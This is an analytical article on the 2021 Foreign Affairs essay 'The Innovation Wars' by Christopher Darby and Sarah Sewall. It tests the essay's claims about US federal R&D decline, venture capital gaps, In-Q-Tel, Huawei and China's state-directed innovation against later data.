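# "The Innovation Wars" (2021): Chris Darby and Sarah Sewall on America's eroding technological advantage

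## What does the essay argue, who wrote it, and who took notice?

*The Innovation Wars* (2021) is an essay by Christopher Darby and Sarah Sewall about the technological rivalry between the United States and China. The magazine Foreign Affairs published it online on 10 February 2021, three weeks after Joe Biden became president, and printed it in the March/April issue with the subtitle "America's Eroding Technological Advantage". Much of it is advice to the new administration. Both authors worked at In-Q-Tel (IQT), a not-for-profit investment firm that the CIA created in 1999 to back startups useful to US security agencies.

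"The Innovation Wars" is about research and development (R&D), the work of producing new knowledge or turning it into new products and processes. Darby and Sewall use a common measure of a country's effort called R&D intensity, which is its R&D spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP). Their main complaint is that the US government backs too narrow a range of technologies and stops helping too early, before a discovery has become something a company can sell. They are less concerned with the size of the budget.

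### The argument

Darby and Sewall start with the early Cold War, when the federal government led innovation. It set up the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Science Foundation and, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, NASA and the military research agency now known as DARPA. Much of the money went to basic research, which is research with no specific use in mind. The government wanted military superiority and got it, with supersonic jets, nuclear submarines and guided missiles. Companies turned the same discoveries into consumer goods. Darby and Sewall trace airbags, lithium batteries and touchscreens to public money.

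Government then lost the lead to large corporations, whose R&D grew as a share of GDP while federal R&D shrank. Corporate laboratories mostly improved what their companies already sold. From the 1970s, and especially during the dot-com boom of the 1990s, the most inventive work moved to startups funded by venture capital, which is private money invested in young companies in exchange for part ownership. Big companies cut back their own research and bought the startups instead.

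Darby and Sewall argue that private and national interests diverge here. Investors judge a venture fund by whether it makes outsize returns within about ten years. Software fits that timetable, but microelectronics (computer chips and related components) does not, because a chip company needs a great deal of capital and may wait decades for a profit. They cite the American firm Accel, which made a fortune from an early investment in Rovio, the Finnish company behind the game Angry Birds, without advancing US interests. The example is memorable but not very strong, since one lucrative investment is little evidence of where the rest of the venture money went.

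Darby had described the mechanism more carefully a year earlier in *The Unseen Conflict* (2020), his testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee. He said American venture capital had become a "pattern recognition business". Investors look for companies that resemble past successes, so they pass over university projects, which are too early for them, and older "hard tech" companies that still have no revenue and need very large sums. Under this explanation, even investors who are serious and very good at their job can leave the same gaps every time.

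The distance between government and industry also grew because skilled researchers left government for better offers and small startups had no lobbyists or lawyers to help them sell to federal agencies. Companies with customers worldwide also had to consider how helping Washington would look abroad, and Darby and Sewall cite Apple's refusal to unlock iPhones for the FBI. Meanwhile, more technology was becoming dual-use, with civilian and military users relying on the same products, and the government depended on products it neither made nor controlled.

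Darby and Sewall think the drift would have mattered less without a rival. China had a policy of military-civil fusion, which coordinates its private companies, state companies and defence industry. They believe its leaders wanted technology as a way to gain power without fighting. A country that buys its phone network, electric grid or payment system from China may give China access to its data and leverage over it. Officials in Washington, meanwhile, watched for ways new technology would strengthen China's military. Their best example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. US officials raised the alarm about the Chinese supplier Huawei only in 2019, when no American company sold a complete network, so they ended up threatening to stop sharing intelligence with close allies without an attractive product to offer them.

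Darby and Sewall list the usual remedies of the time: more R&D money, easier visas, more home-grown talent, and partnerships with industry and allies. They call much of this sensible, but write that the deeper fault is "a flawed understanding of which technologies matter" and of how to foster them. If officials equate security with weapons, extra money will go to hypersonic flight and fighter jets and largely miss biotechnology. If the government pays for research and leaves the rest to private investors, extra money will produce more results that stay in the laboratory or end up with foreign owners. A bigger budget spent through the same channels would therefore reproduce the same gaps. Darby and Sewall still describe Biden's campaign promise of some $300 billion for breakthrough technologies as a good start.

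A reader can accept half of the thesis without the other, for instance by agreeing that chips and biotechnology bear on national security but doubting that government is any good at bringing them to market. Darby and Sewall propose a remedy for each half. To help government choose which technologies to support, they want a net assessment of global technology and market trends. The term comes from defence planning and means a comparison of one's own position with rivals'. Officials would use the assessment to settle on a handful of priorities. To help government foster technologies, they want publicly funded investment firms that take equity stakes. An equity stake is part ownership, so unlike a grant, it gives the funder a share that gains value if the company succeeds.

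### What the testimony had and the essay left out

Darby and Sewall write little about supply chains or allies, two themes that dominated later discussion of technology policy. They briefly mention supply chains as one of the new weak points that dual-use technology creates. They return to the subject by implication when they complain that, in microelectronics, the government has concentrated on securing current supplies when it should have been funding innovation. Allies appear in the list of sensible conventional wisdom, then as the governments that Washington pressed over Huawei, and near the end as possible buyers of American infrastructure. Darby and Sewall float an international effort on disinformation or 5G but offer no plan for sharing research with other countries.

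The gap is odd because Darby had been specific about both on 12 February 2020, almost exactly a year earlier. Speaking in a personal capacity, he asked Congress for a long-term national technology strategy, written jointly by government and the private sector, and for an investment plan that began with R&D investment coordinated across the US government "and its allies". He also wanted immediate funding for chip fabrication and packaging in the United States. American chip startups mostly design chips and have no factories, so they had to rely on TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea for the most advanced manufacturing. Darby told the subcommittee that this "must be remedied".

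Darby was also more hopeful about mobile networks in 2020. He said 5G and its successor, 6G, were still "winnable" over the coming decade and praised a Senate bill that would have set aside $750 million for research into American alternatives. In the essay, he and Sewall write that by 2019 Washington could do little about Huawei, though they keep 5G innovation as a possible short-term priority. The simplest explanation for the differences is a change of emphasis for a general readership. Sewall had not overlooked supply chains, since she spoke on a panel about them in January 2021. Still, the essay's programme is more purely national than the one Darby had put to Congress.

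### The authors and their employer

Darby had been chief executive of In-Q-Tel since 2006. He came from the chipmaker Intel, where he was a vice president, and left in 2023 to run venture investments at the investment firm Cerberus. Sewall was In-Q-Tel's executive vice president for policy. Her background was more in government and human rights than in business. *Dr. Sarah Sewall*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists a post as under secretary of state from 2014 to 2017 and more than a decade of teaching at Harvard. She now leads an In-Q-Tel investing initiative named Compass, according to *Advisory Board*, a page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

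According to the CIA's own history of the firm, *In-Q-Tel*, the agency wanted it because CIA leaders felt they were falling behind. By the 1990s the commercial market led in information technology and had attracted talent and capital. Ruth David, who had headed the CIA's science and technology directorate, came up with the idea. In 1998 a small team spent four months testing it with investors, executives and congressional staff. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, then founded the firm as an independent non-profit. The CIA wrote a contract with it outside the normal federal purchasing rules and gave up any right to approve individual deals.

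The designers also hoped that In-Q-Tel would become self-sustaining and need less CIA money. So far it has not. German reported in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025), an article for Fortune, that the firm held roughly $1 billion in assets in 2025 and still received around $100 million a year from taxpayers. Its work has spread well beyond the CIA. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, announced that In-Q-Tel would scout technology for it in six areas, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026).

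Darby and Sewall disclose that they work for In-Q-Tel's parent company, and they recommend that Washington apply the In-Q-Tel model to broader priorities. This conflict of interest matters much more for some parts of the essay than for others. Anyone can check what they write about federal research budgets or Huawei's rise against public records, but the claim that the model works is harder for outsiders to check because they have so little information. German found that In-Q-Tel keeps some investments secret and will not disclose the total it has invested. He also noted press criticism of the chief executive's $2 million salary and of board members' ties to companies the firm had backed. Darby and Sewall provide no failure rate and no comparison with grants. They name one investment, the mapping startup Keyhole, which became Google Earth.

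Keyhole is also a slightly awkward example. The CIA meant In-Q-Tel to invest mainly where the agency's needs and private investors' interests already overlapped, and Keyhole was such a case. In-Q-Tel invested in 2003, and two years later Google was offering the product to the public. Darby and Sewall worry most about technologies that private investors avoid. In-Q-Tel has moved some way in that direction. Its chief of staff told German that the firm is happy with companies whose markets are too small to attract ordinary venture capitalists, so long as they have some customers outside government. But success with small markets does not show that the model can handle technologies that take decades to turn a profit.

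Darby and Sewall's position at In-Q-Tel also gives them relevant knowledge. In-Q-Tel looks into about 1,000 companies a year, so its managers see firsthand which kinds of company struggle to raise money. They are better sources on that narrow question than most academics.

### Who took notice

The essay drew little visible response. In July 2021 *Guofang Yicui*, a translation journal published by Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, ran it in Chinese under licence. The translator turned In-Q-Tel into "IQT Telecom". Darby and Sewall had also called military strength "table stakes", the minimum a player needs to join the game, which the translator changed to the tip of the iceberg. Neither error changes the argument. The translation shows that editors at a defence ministry with an obvious stake in the rivalry thought the essay worth their readers' time, but not that anyone acted on it.

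A Spanish summary had appeared by 28 February 2021 on the site of an economics institute at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. In *The Innovation Wars*, Pérez (2021) summarized the essay part by part, then used it to discuss how war is changing as civilian technologies end up as military ones. Her summary is unreliable on details. She writes that Intel renamed itself In-Q-Tel and that NASA became DARPA, and she mistakes intelligence-sharing with allies for cooperation on artificial intelligence. More seriously, she writes that government R&D doubled as a share of GDP between 1964 and 1994. In the essay, corporate R&D nearly doubled while the government's share fell by more than half, and that divergence is the core of the historical argument.

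In-Q-Tel promoted the essay in a short notice, IQT's *The Innovation Wars*, and listed it in a longer catalogue of its policy work, IQT's *National Innovation Policy*. In the catalogue, the essay appears midway through a campaign. Sewall and Michael Vickers had written about "innovation gaps" for the Lawfare blog in August 2020. In November 2023, Sewall and Steve Bowsher, who was about to succeed Darby, were still arguing that faith in the private sector had displaced the government's old role as a catalyst.

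Searches for the title turn up no published letters, replies or scholarly papers that cite the essay, so if it started an argument among specialists, the argument left little trace. But a title search is a weak test because it misses footnotes and anything behind a paywall, and the essay has probably been cited at least once.

It was also one of many papers on the subject. On 13 January 2021, four weeks before the essay went online, CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021) called for a national technology strategy to meet the challenge from China, with net assessments and a repeatable process for setting priorities. CNAS went much further on the themes that Darby and Sewall passed over, proposing a formal technology alliance, international research centres and more diverse supply chains. It was warier of government action distorting markets and rejected "picking winners and losers", which a public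 fund buying shares in companies can hardly avoid trying to do.

On 19 March the economist Robert Atkinson, president of a technology policy think tank, published *Time for a New National Innovation System for Security and Prosperity* (2021) in a National Defense University journal. He told nearly the same Cold War story as Darby and Sewall, with many of the same agencies. Atkinson blamed "market fundamentalism", the belief that government should do very little to support innovation, and wanted to keep production as well as invention in the country. He also opposed industrial policy built around climate goals, while Darby and Sewall count clean energy among the neglected national needs.

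The people overlapped as well as the ideas. Darby sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, according to George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI, 2021), which hosted a talk by him the day after the essay went online. Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, also sat on the commission, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Board Chair*. CNAS endorsed the commission's proposal for a national research cloud, which would provide shared computing infrastructure for researchers. CNAS also hosted Sewall's supply-chain panel that January.

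Even the essay's basic demand was not new. The Trump administration had issued a national strategy for critical and emerging technologies in October 2020, which CNAS criticized for lacking guidance on how to carry it out. An official who came to support setting national technology priorities in 2021 could have got the idea from any of these documents or from Darby in person. Crediting the essay in particular would require a bill, memo or memoir that mentions it.

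## Did the United States stop funding the research it needs?

Darby and Sewall begin their account of American decline with the federal research budget. Their main figures, that the government spent 1.86% of GDP on R&D in 1964 and 0.83% in 1994, match the official series published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, in *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D, and ratio of R&D*. The share fell to 0.66% in 2000, rose to 0.87% in 2009 and had fallen to 0.63% by 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

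They are less accurate about companies. They write that corporate R&D "nearly doubled" as a percentage of GDP over the same thirty years. In the current series, business-funded R&D rose from 0.86% of GDP in 1964 to 1.36% in 1994, an increase of 58%, and reached double its 1964 level only around 1999. NCSES revises past years, so an older edition may have had different figures. They may also have confused the share of GDP with the share of all American R&D that companies paid for, which did nearly double, from 31% in 1964 to 59% in 1994. By 2022 companies were paying for 75% and the federal government for 18%, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025).

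Darby and Sewall also write that R&D took 17% of discretionary federal spending in 1964. Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year, so it excludes Social Security pensions and interest on the debt. Federal R&D came to $12.8 billion that year, unadjusted for inflation, according to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026). The government's historical budget tables put discretionary spending at about $79 billion. R&D's share was therefore about 16%, which is close enough to 17% given that the R&D series runs by calendar year and the budget by fiscal year.

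### A smaller share of a bigger economy

Federal research funding can grow even while it falls as a percentage of GDP. In 2017 dollars, which remove the effect of inflation, American GDP was $4,205 billion in 1964, and 1.86% of that is about $78 billion. By 1994 GDP had grown to $11,115 billion, so 0.83% of it was a little over $92 billion. In 2024 the federal government spent $148 billion, nearly twice as much as in 1964. The last column of the table comes mostly from NCSES's *Federal Funding for Research Increased from 2010 to 2022*.

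| Year | Federal R&D (% of GDP) | Business R&D (% of GDP) | Federal R&D (billions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 78.4 |
| 1975 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 66.7 |
| 1987 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 110.3 |
| 1994 | 0.83 | 1.36 | 92.7 |
| 2009 | 0.87 | 1.70 | 142.0 |
| 2020 | 0.69 | 2.44 | 140.5 |
| 2024 | 0.63 | 2.54 | 148 |

Darby and Sewall write that, as government research funding declined relative to GDP and to private spending, there was also "less money overall". Funding did decline relative to both. Total funding also fell during some stretches, such as the late 1960s to 1975 and 1987 to 2000, but not over the period as a whole. When they were writing, the federal government was spending almost 80% more on research than in 1964, after adjusting for inflation.

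The dollar amount is the better guide to how many laboratories and scientists the government can pay for, although research costs may have risen faster than prices in general. The share of GDP better reflects the government's influence over the direction of American technology, and that influence has clearly shrunk.

The country as a whole increased its R&D spending from 2.79% of GDP in 1964 to 3.39% in 2023, and Gowder, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, gives the same 3.39% for 2024. The OECD estimates that China had caught up by then. In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the official definition of R&D, which lowered the business figures. The small dip in business R&D from 2.59% of GDP in 2022 to 2.54% in 2024 may therefore reflect this change in reporting.

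Federal R&D funding has since started to fall in absolute terms as well. In March 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported that the US government's R&D budget had dropped 7.9% in 2025 after inflation. By November the estimate was 7.8%, according to *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026). Preliminary American figures on the money agencies committed show a smaller decline. The five agencies that spend most on R&D committed about $175 billion in fiscal year 2025, down from $181 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. The phrase "less money overall" fits 2025 better than the decades Darby and Sewall had in mind.

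None of these government figures include tax breaks for companies that do research. Across the OECD, such breaks grew from 6% of public support for R&D in 2000 to 18% in 2024, according to Gibson. Counting them would raise the figures, but tax breaks do little to steer money towards national priorities, as Darby and Sewall want, because the companies choose what to work on.

### Did government look for breakthroughs?

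Darby and Sewall think the shift from public to private money changed what kind of research was done, as well as who paid for it. They say much government money went into "game-changing discoveries", while companies mostly improved products they already had. Nobody collects statistics on breakthroughs. NCSES divides R&D into basic research, applied research (which has a practical aim) and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new products and processes. Development is only a rough stand-in for incremental work, because major advances can also take a great deal of development, as the first nuclear submarine did.

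Even allowing for that, the Cold War figures are surprising. In 1964 the federal government spent $25.5 billion on research and $52.9 billion on development, again in 2017 dollars, so two-thirds of the money went to development. In 2023 it spent $86.4 billion on research and $54.5 billion on development. NCSES's *Since the 1950s, Federal R&D Funding Has Shifted from Development to Research* (2025) uses a different series, based on the money agencies commit, and shows the same shift. Research rose from 26% of the total in fiscal year 1956 to 49% in 2024, while development fell from 65% to 48%. Part of that fall reflects a change in definition, because since 2016 the series has excluded some late work on weapons, such as upgrades to systems already in service. That change does not explain why research spending more than tripled between 1964 and 2023.

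In the 1960s, the federal government spent most of its R&D money on turning knowledge into working machines, which it often bought itself, rather than on open-ended science. This complicates Darby and Sewall's history but helps their case for a different policy. Federal development spending was worth about the same in 2023 as in 1964, although the economy had grown more than fivefold. Their complaint that Washington pays for discoveries and leaves the rest to the market fairly describes how the federal budget changed.

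The complaint is only partly true of biotechnology. Darby and Sewall write that the government does not consider it a priority, yet federal agencies committed $46 billion to the life sciences in fiscal year 2024, more than to any other field except engineering. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) estimates that defence fell from about 85% of federal R&D in the Sputnik era to roughly 49%, mainly because biomedical research grew. Most of the life sciences money is for health, however, and Darby and Sewall also had in mind uses such as disease-resistant wheat and nylon made by engineered microbes. About 85% of the money pays for research, which leaves little for development. Companies do much of that later work. They spent $136 billion on biotechnology R&D in 2023, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*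 (2026).

Darby and Sewall's claims about companies are better supported. Basic research made up 6% of business R&D in 2023, compared with 24% of federal R&D in 2024. But business R&D is now so large that companies paid for 34% of the country's basic research in 2024, up from 19% in 2000, while the federal share fell from 58% to 40%. Basic research from all sources grew from 0.35% of GDP in 1964 to 0.50% in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D-to-GDP Ratio Reached 3.43% in 2022*. The United States kept funding basic research but came to depend more on companies, which can choose subjects that suit them and keep the results to themselves.

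Some officials want to go further in that direction. According to *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said in an October 2026 interview that science was slowing down and that the private sector should take a bigger role. Donovan considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. Darby and Sewall would presumably object to Kratsios's remedy, since they think private investors leave predictable gaps.

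### Why venture capital prefers software

Those gaps arise partly from how venture funds work. A fund's managers raise money from pension funds, university endowments and other investors. They spend the first few of the fund's ten years choosing startups and the rest trying to sell their stakes, to larger companies or on the stock market. Most startups disappoint, so each one needs a chance of returning enough to cover several losses.

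A fund also needs its wins to come soon, because it is supposed to close after about ten years. A stake that grows tenfold in five years earns about 58% a year, but one that takes twenty years to grow that much earns only about 12%. A few programmers can build a software product, find out quickly whether people want it and serve extra customers at almost no cost. A chip company has to pay for expensive design tools and trial production before it knows whether its product works. It has to raise money repeatedly, and each round shrinks the first investors' share. So a fund manager can believe that the country needs better chips and still serve the fund's investors well by backing software.

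Software companies received between 44% and 59% of American venture capital every year from 2013 to 2024, according to the National Science Board. Biotechnology received 6% to 9%, and computer hardware, which includes chips, received even less.

The ten-year fund is less clearly to blame. Large corporations have no such deadline, yet 42% of American business R&D in 2023 also went into software, counting the software built into other products. Biotechnology startups also attract more venture money than hardware, even though a new drug can easily take more than ten years to reach patients. This is probably because drug companies buy promising startups long before the startups have a product to sell, so the fund gets its money back in time. If so, chip startups may lack companies willing to buy them early as much as they lack patient investors.

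Venture capital is also unsteady, and a technology that needs twenty years of support will go through several swings in funding. Worldwide investment peaked at $694 billion in 2021, the year the essay came out, and was about half that in 2024. In the United States, every critical technology that the National Science Board tracks received less in 2024 than in 2021. The number of companies formed to develop university technology also fell, from 1,125 in 2020 to 951 in 2024.

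### Chips and the factories in Asia

The reliance on Asian factories that Darby described to Congress reduced costs for American chip startups by sparing them the most expensive part of the business. But it also meant that a war or blockade in East Asia could cut off their production.

The wider industry moved in the same direction. In 2002 and 2003, the United States and Japan together accounted for 53% of world chip production, measured by the value producers add to their materials. In 2024, China accounted for 30%, Taiwan for 22% and the United States for 19%. These figures combine simple and advanced chips, so they are a poor measure of dependence on Taiwan for the most advanced ones.

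Darby and Sewall contrast securing the supply of chips with funding better ones. The two aims are easy to confuse because both involve spending public money on chips. A new factory in the United States protects the supply if trade with Taiwan stops, but it may only make existing designs. Research into new designs and materials may produce a better chip that still has to be made in Taiwan. The country needed both factories and research, and Congress later provided for both in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

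Some evidence supports Darby and Sewall's worry about innovation. According to the National Science Board, American chip patents are still more likely to be heavily cited than any other country's, but the share that are heavily cited fell between 2010 and 2021. That looks more like a weakening American lead than a field nobody would fund.

### The private money that did arrive

Since then, private spending has risen sharply on some of the technologies Darby and Sewall worried about. The OECD tracks 60 of the world's largest corporate R&D spenders, whose R&D spending grew by 5.6% after inflation in 2025 and was 13.9% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, Gibson reports. Software companies increased theirs by 23%, and makers of computer hardware and electronics by 20%. Nvidia, Meta and Samsung increased theirs fastest, which the OECD links to frontier AI, the most capable AI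 models.

Darby and Sewall wrote that the private sector was not adequately funding innovation in microelectronics. That is now doubtful for the chips that AI needs, such as those designed by the American company Nvidia. The money came from large, established companies, which play only a small part in their account of the years after the 1990s. Darby and Sewall may still be right about chips in less demand, since the OECD's hardware figures do not separate types of chip and so cannot rule this out.

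Defence is harder to judge. In-Q-Tel backed Palantir and Anduril, which have become prominent military suppliers, but two successes, like the Angry Birds example, are weak evidence about the whole market. Public money still matters a great deal. The Defense Department committed $56 billion to R&D by companies in fiscal year 2024, 80% of all federal R&D money going to business. The car and aerospace companies among the OECD's 60 cut their R&D for the fourth half-year in a row, but this is little guide to American defence startups because the group is global and combines the two industries.

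Frontier AI fits the essay's argument least well. Private investors and large technology companies paid for most of it without needing a government investment fund, even though it takes enormous sums up front, its profits are uncertain and it matters to national security. On Darby and Sewall's reasoning, those conditions should have made private investors hesitate. American businesses were already spending $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, about a third of what the federal government committed to R&D of every kind the following year.

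Darby and Sewall have a partial defence. They grouped AI with hypersonic flight and quantum computing, as technologies with obvious military uses that Washington already wanted to support, rather than with the neglected technologies. AI is also largely software, so startups could show results quickly, and rich technology companies were ready to invest in them or buy them. Public money had also paid for some of the earlier academic research.

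The boom is also narrow. In the first half of 2026, R&D by the life sciences companies in the OECD's group grew by only 2%. AI may be making it harder for other fields to attract money and engineers, though their slow growth does not prove this. AI does show that private investors will fund technologies that are expensive and slow to pay off if they expect a large enough market. The case for public investment is therefore strongest for technologies whose market is small or very far off, and there are fewer of these than Darby and Sewall originally listed.

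## Was the essay right about China's state-directed innovation?

Darby and Sewall describe Chinese innovation as a two-stage process. The state first helps companies and laboratories with research grants, government-backed loans, shared data, training programmes, and land or office space. The companies then sell their technology abroad, and the countries that buy it come to depend on China. Darby and Sewall call these exports "China's Trojan horse". A buyer of a Chinese phone network, for instance, has to worry that China could disrupt it in a crisis.

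### Military-civil fusion

Darby and Sewall put military-civil fusion at the centre of the first stage. Kennedy (2026) gives the fullest later assessment of the policy in *The Power of Innovation*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on eight years of research. He found that the programme was smaller than its reputation suggests. Xi Jinping, China's leader, built most of its institutions between 2013 and 2017 and made himself head of the commission in charge. But the investment funds dedicated to it totalled only about $106 billion between 2010 and 2024, roughly 3% of estimated Chinese military spending in those years.

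Kennedy calls the policy "more about matchmaking than financing". Officials created certification systems and websites that let ordinary companies bid for military work, and some did. Researchers at Georgetown University compiled almost 3,000 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Over 70% of the companies that won more than one contract were typical commercial AI firms. Kennedy thinks civilian companies have probably also contributed to drones, satellites and reusable rockets. But state-owned defence companies still develop most of the main weapons, and the military hesitates to trust private firms with its secrets.

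In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, takes a view closer to Darby and Sewall's. He writes that China has no meaningful separation between civilian and military life, so civilian breakthroughs pass directly to the security services and armed forces. He gives no evidence for this. Kennedy's account is more convincing because it cites contracts and fund totals, though he warns that China publishes very little about results.

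Darby and Sewall warned Washington about a policy that Chinese planners had partly copied from the United States. The planners cited a 1994 report by a research office of Congress on integrating civilian and military industry, and they studied DARPA and American research grants for small businesses.

Darby and Sewall also stretch the term "fusion" to cover nearly everything the Chinese state does for technology. Their main example, 5G, is mostly ordinary industrial policy, in which the state helps a company that sells to commercial phone operators. China spends far more on such policy than on fusion. Its general state-backed investment funds, known as guidance funds, came to $1.1 trillion over the period Kennedy studied. State support for technology could therefore be enormous even if fusion were a modest programme.

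### Huawei and 5G

Darby and Sewall cite a December 2019 Wall Street Journal estimate that Huawei had received about $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of that was loans, credit lines and other finance from state lenders. Tax savings made up $25 billion, discounts on land $2 billion and grants $1.6 billion. Huawei called the Journal's article false and said government subsidies had come to less than 0.3% of its revenue over ten years.

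Huawei and the Journal were mostly counting different things. Huawei's percentage covered only subsidies in the narrow sense, and the Journal's own figure for grants is also about 0.3% of what Huawei earned in that decade. The $75 billion combines gifts with loans that borrowers have to repay, so it overstates what the help was worth, although cheap credit for customers can win a contract. Huawei itself spent $205.9 billion on R&D between 2010 and 2024, according to Kennedy. State help probably explains more about its prices and its customers' financing than about the quality of its equipment.

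Darby and Sewall's claims that Washington raised the alarm about Huawei only in 2019, and that by then it was too late to do much, are both doubtful. The House Intelligence Committee had publicly warned American companies against buying from Huawei in 2012. In July 2020, seven months before the essay appeared, Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Those companies could buy instead from Finland's Nokia or Sweden's Ericsson, a large rival that the essay does not mention.

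Huawei's annual reports show that its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, after American export controls cut off its supply of advanced chips and it sold one of its phone brands. By 2024 revenue had largely recovered, to 862 billion. Kennedy found that China's growing influence over international technical standards is most visible in mobile broadband, where Huawei works, but that China cannot dictate the outcome in any single industry.

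Darby and Sewall fear spying and sabotage through 5G networks but give no example of either. China has since used other countries' dependence against them by withholding supplies. Sullivan points to its decision to cut off processed rare earths and magnets during trade disputes. He also shares the essay's concern about infrastructure, and describes Chinese sellers offering developing countries phone equipment, cloud services, surveillance systems and payment platforms with cheap financing. The essay's worry about dependence has held up, but its examples did not include withheld supplies, which is how dependence first caused serious trouble.

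### The forecast about R&D spending

Darby and Sewall wrote that, on current trends, China would overtake the United States in R&D spending by 2025. Whether it did depends on how one converts yuan into dollars.

The usual method for such comparisons is purchasing power parity (PPP), which converts currencies according to what they buy. If things that cost one dollar in the United States cost 3.5 yuan in China, statisticians count 3.5 yuan as a dollar, whatever the market exchange rate. This makes sense for research because much of the money goes to salaries, and a Chinese engineer may do the same work as an American for fewer dollars. But the OECD cautions that statisticians may revise these rates heavily and design them for whole economies. The rates reflect low Chinese rents, for instance, which do not make imported laboratory equipment cheaper.

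China spent about 3.63 trillion yuan on R&D in 2024, and the United States spent $1.01 trillion. The OECD's three comparisons follow.

| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | Chinese R&D in 2024 (trillions of dollars) | Share of US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP for 2024 | 3.5 | 1.03 | 102% |
| PPP for 2020 | 4 | about 0.9 | 90–95% |
| Market exchange rate | about 7.2 | about 0.5 | about 50% |

(The OECD mentions an exchange rate of 6 yuan, but its figure of 50% implies a little over 7.)

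The PPP dollar totals come from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, which treats the crossover as settled. Darby and Sewall were almost certainly using PPP too, because at exchange rates China had reached only 44% of the American level by 2014, and that trend would not have reached parity by 2025. By that measure, their forecast came true a year early, but the margin was so small that a revision of the price data could erase it. Comparable official figures for 2025 are due in March 2027.

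China's own state news agency still describes the country as the world's second-largest investor in R&D (Xinhua, *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025*, 2026). Spending reached 3.93 trillion yuan in 2025, or 2.8% of GDP, which remains well below the American 3.4%.

The total also includes little basic research, which received only 7% of Chinese spending in 2025, around half the American share. About 81% went to experimental development. Spending on basic research grew by 13.3% that year, faster than the rest, so China is trying to change the balance. For now it spends most heavily on improving products, the focus that Darby and Sewall considered the weakness of American corporations.

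### Who pays and who steers

Companies accounted for 77.4% of Chinese R&D in 2025, close to the proportion American companies pay for, so Chinese innovation is not "state-directed" if that means the state pays for most of the research. But a government can steer research it does not pay for. A company may choose a project because a city offers it land, a state bank offers a cheap loan or a ministry has promised to buy the product. The 77.4% also includes state-owned companies.

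China's central government steers AI by setting targets, which local governments turn into their own instructions, according to Harvard D3. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to help bring its robots into local car production. State-linked organizations also accounted for nearly a quarter of the generative AI services registered with China's internet regulator by early 2026.

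Patents offer some evidence that the state's role in Chinese innovation is useful. For *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents and traced which patents cited which. Universities and state-owned companies had a larger role in China than in the United States. Private Chinese firms were more likely to cite those institutions' patents than the patents of other private firms, whereas most citations to American university patents came from other academic institutions. This fits Darby and Sewall's complaint that American public research stays in the laboratory. Still, a citation is only indirect evidence that a company used an idea, and it doesn't measure what the idea cost.

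State-directed innovation may be very expensive. Sullivan thinks central coordination lets China quickly align money, regulation and government purchasing, but he also writes of "massive capital misallocation". The state subsidizes companies that compete fiercely. Most fail, but a few come to dominate an industry worldwide. Darby and Sewall discuss Huawei but say almost nothing about the subsidized companies that failed.

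State support also doesn't reliably produce companies like Huawei. Kennedy counts electric vehicles and pharmaceuticals as successes, and commercial aircraft and advanced chips as failures so far. He thinks China does best where the technology is moderately difficult, companies can learn step by step, and large-scale production cuts costs. China's results also depend on foreign companies. Foreign carmakers had developed electric vehicles but underinvested in them, while foreign chip companies and their governments guarded their lead closely.

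His smallest example is the ballpoint pen. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country had to import the tips, and the government gave Chinese producers over $20 million to make their own. A state steelmaker announced success two years later, but imports were still growing in 2023.

This record counts against Darby and Sewall's prediction that it was "only a matter of time" before China moved up in microelectronics. Chinese companies have made real progress in memory chips. But Nvidia holds over 90% of the world market for AI processors, where Kennedy expects China to remain a follower because its American rivals keep advancing too. American chip companies spend an average of 17.7% of their sales on R&D, compared with 9.2% for Chinese companies. Meanwhile, China makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries, according to Sullivan, but Darby and Sewall mention Chinese investment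 in green energy only once, in a list.

### Artificial intelligence

Darby and Sewall's claim that China publishes more AI papers than the United States has held up. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that China publishes the most AI papers of any country and has gained sharply on the United States in citation-weighted papers. China also granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023, compared with 48,197 in the United States. But China grants more patents of every kind, and AI made up about a fifth of all patents granted in each country. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American frontier work than American inventors rely on Chinese frontier work.

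Darby and Sewall attribute part of China's success to the huge amounts of data that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent collect from their users. That explanation suited facial recognition, the business of SenseTime, which they describe as reputedly the world's most valuable AI company. SenseTime is no longer the obvious example of a Chinese AI company, and user data does less to explain the Chinese language models that later became famous. Alibaba makes one family of them, Qwen, but DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, the startup that makes Kimi, did not begin with vast consumer businesses.

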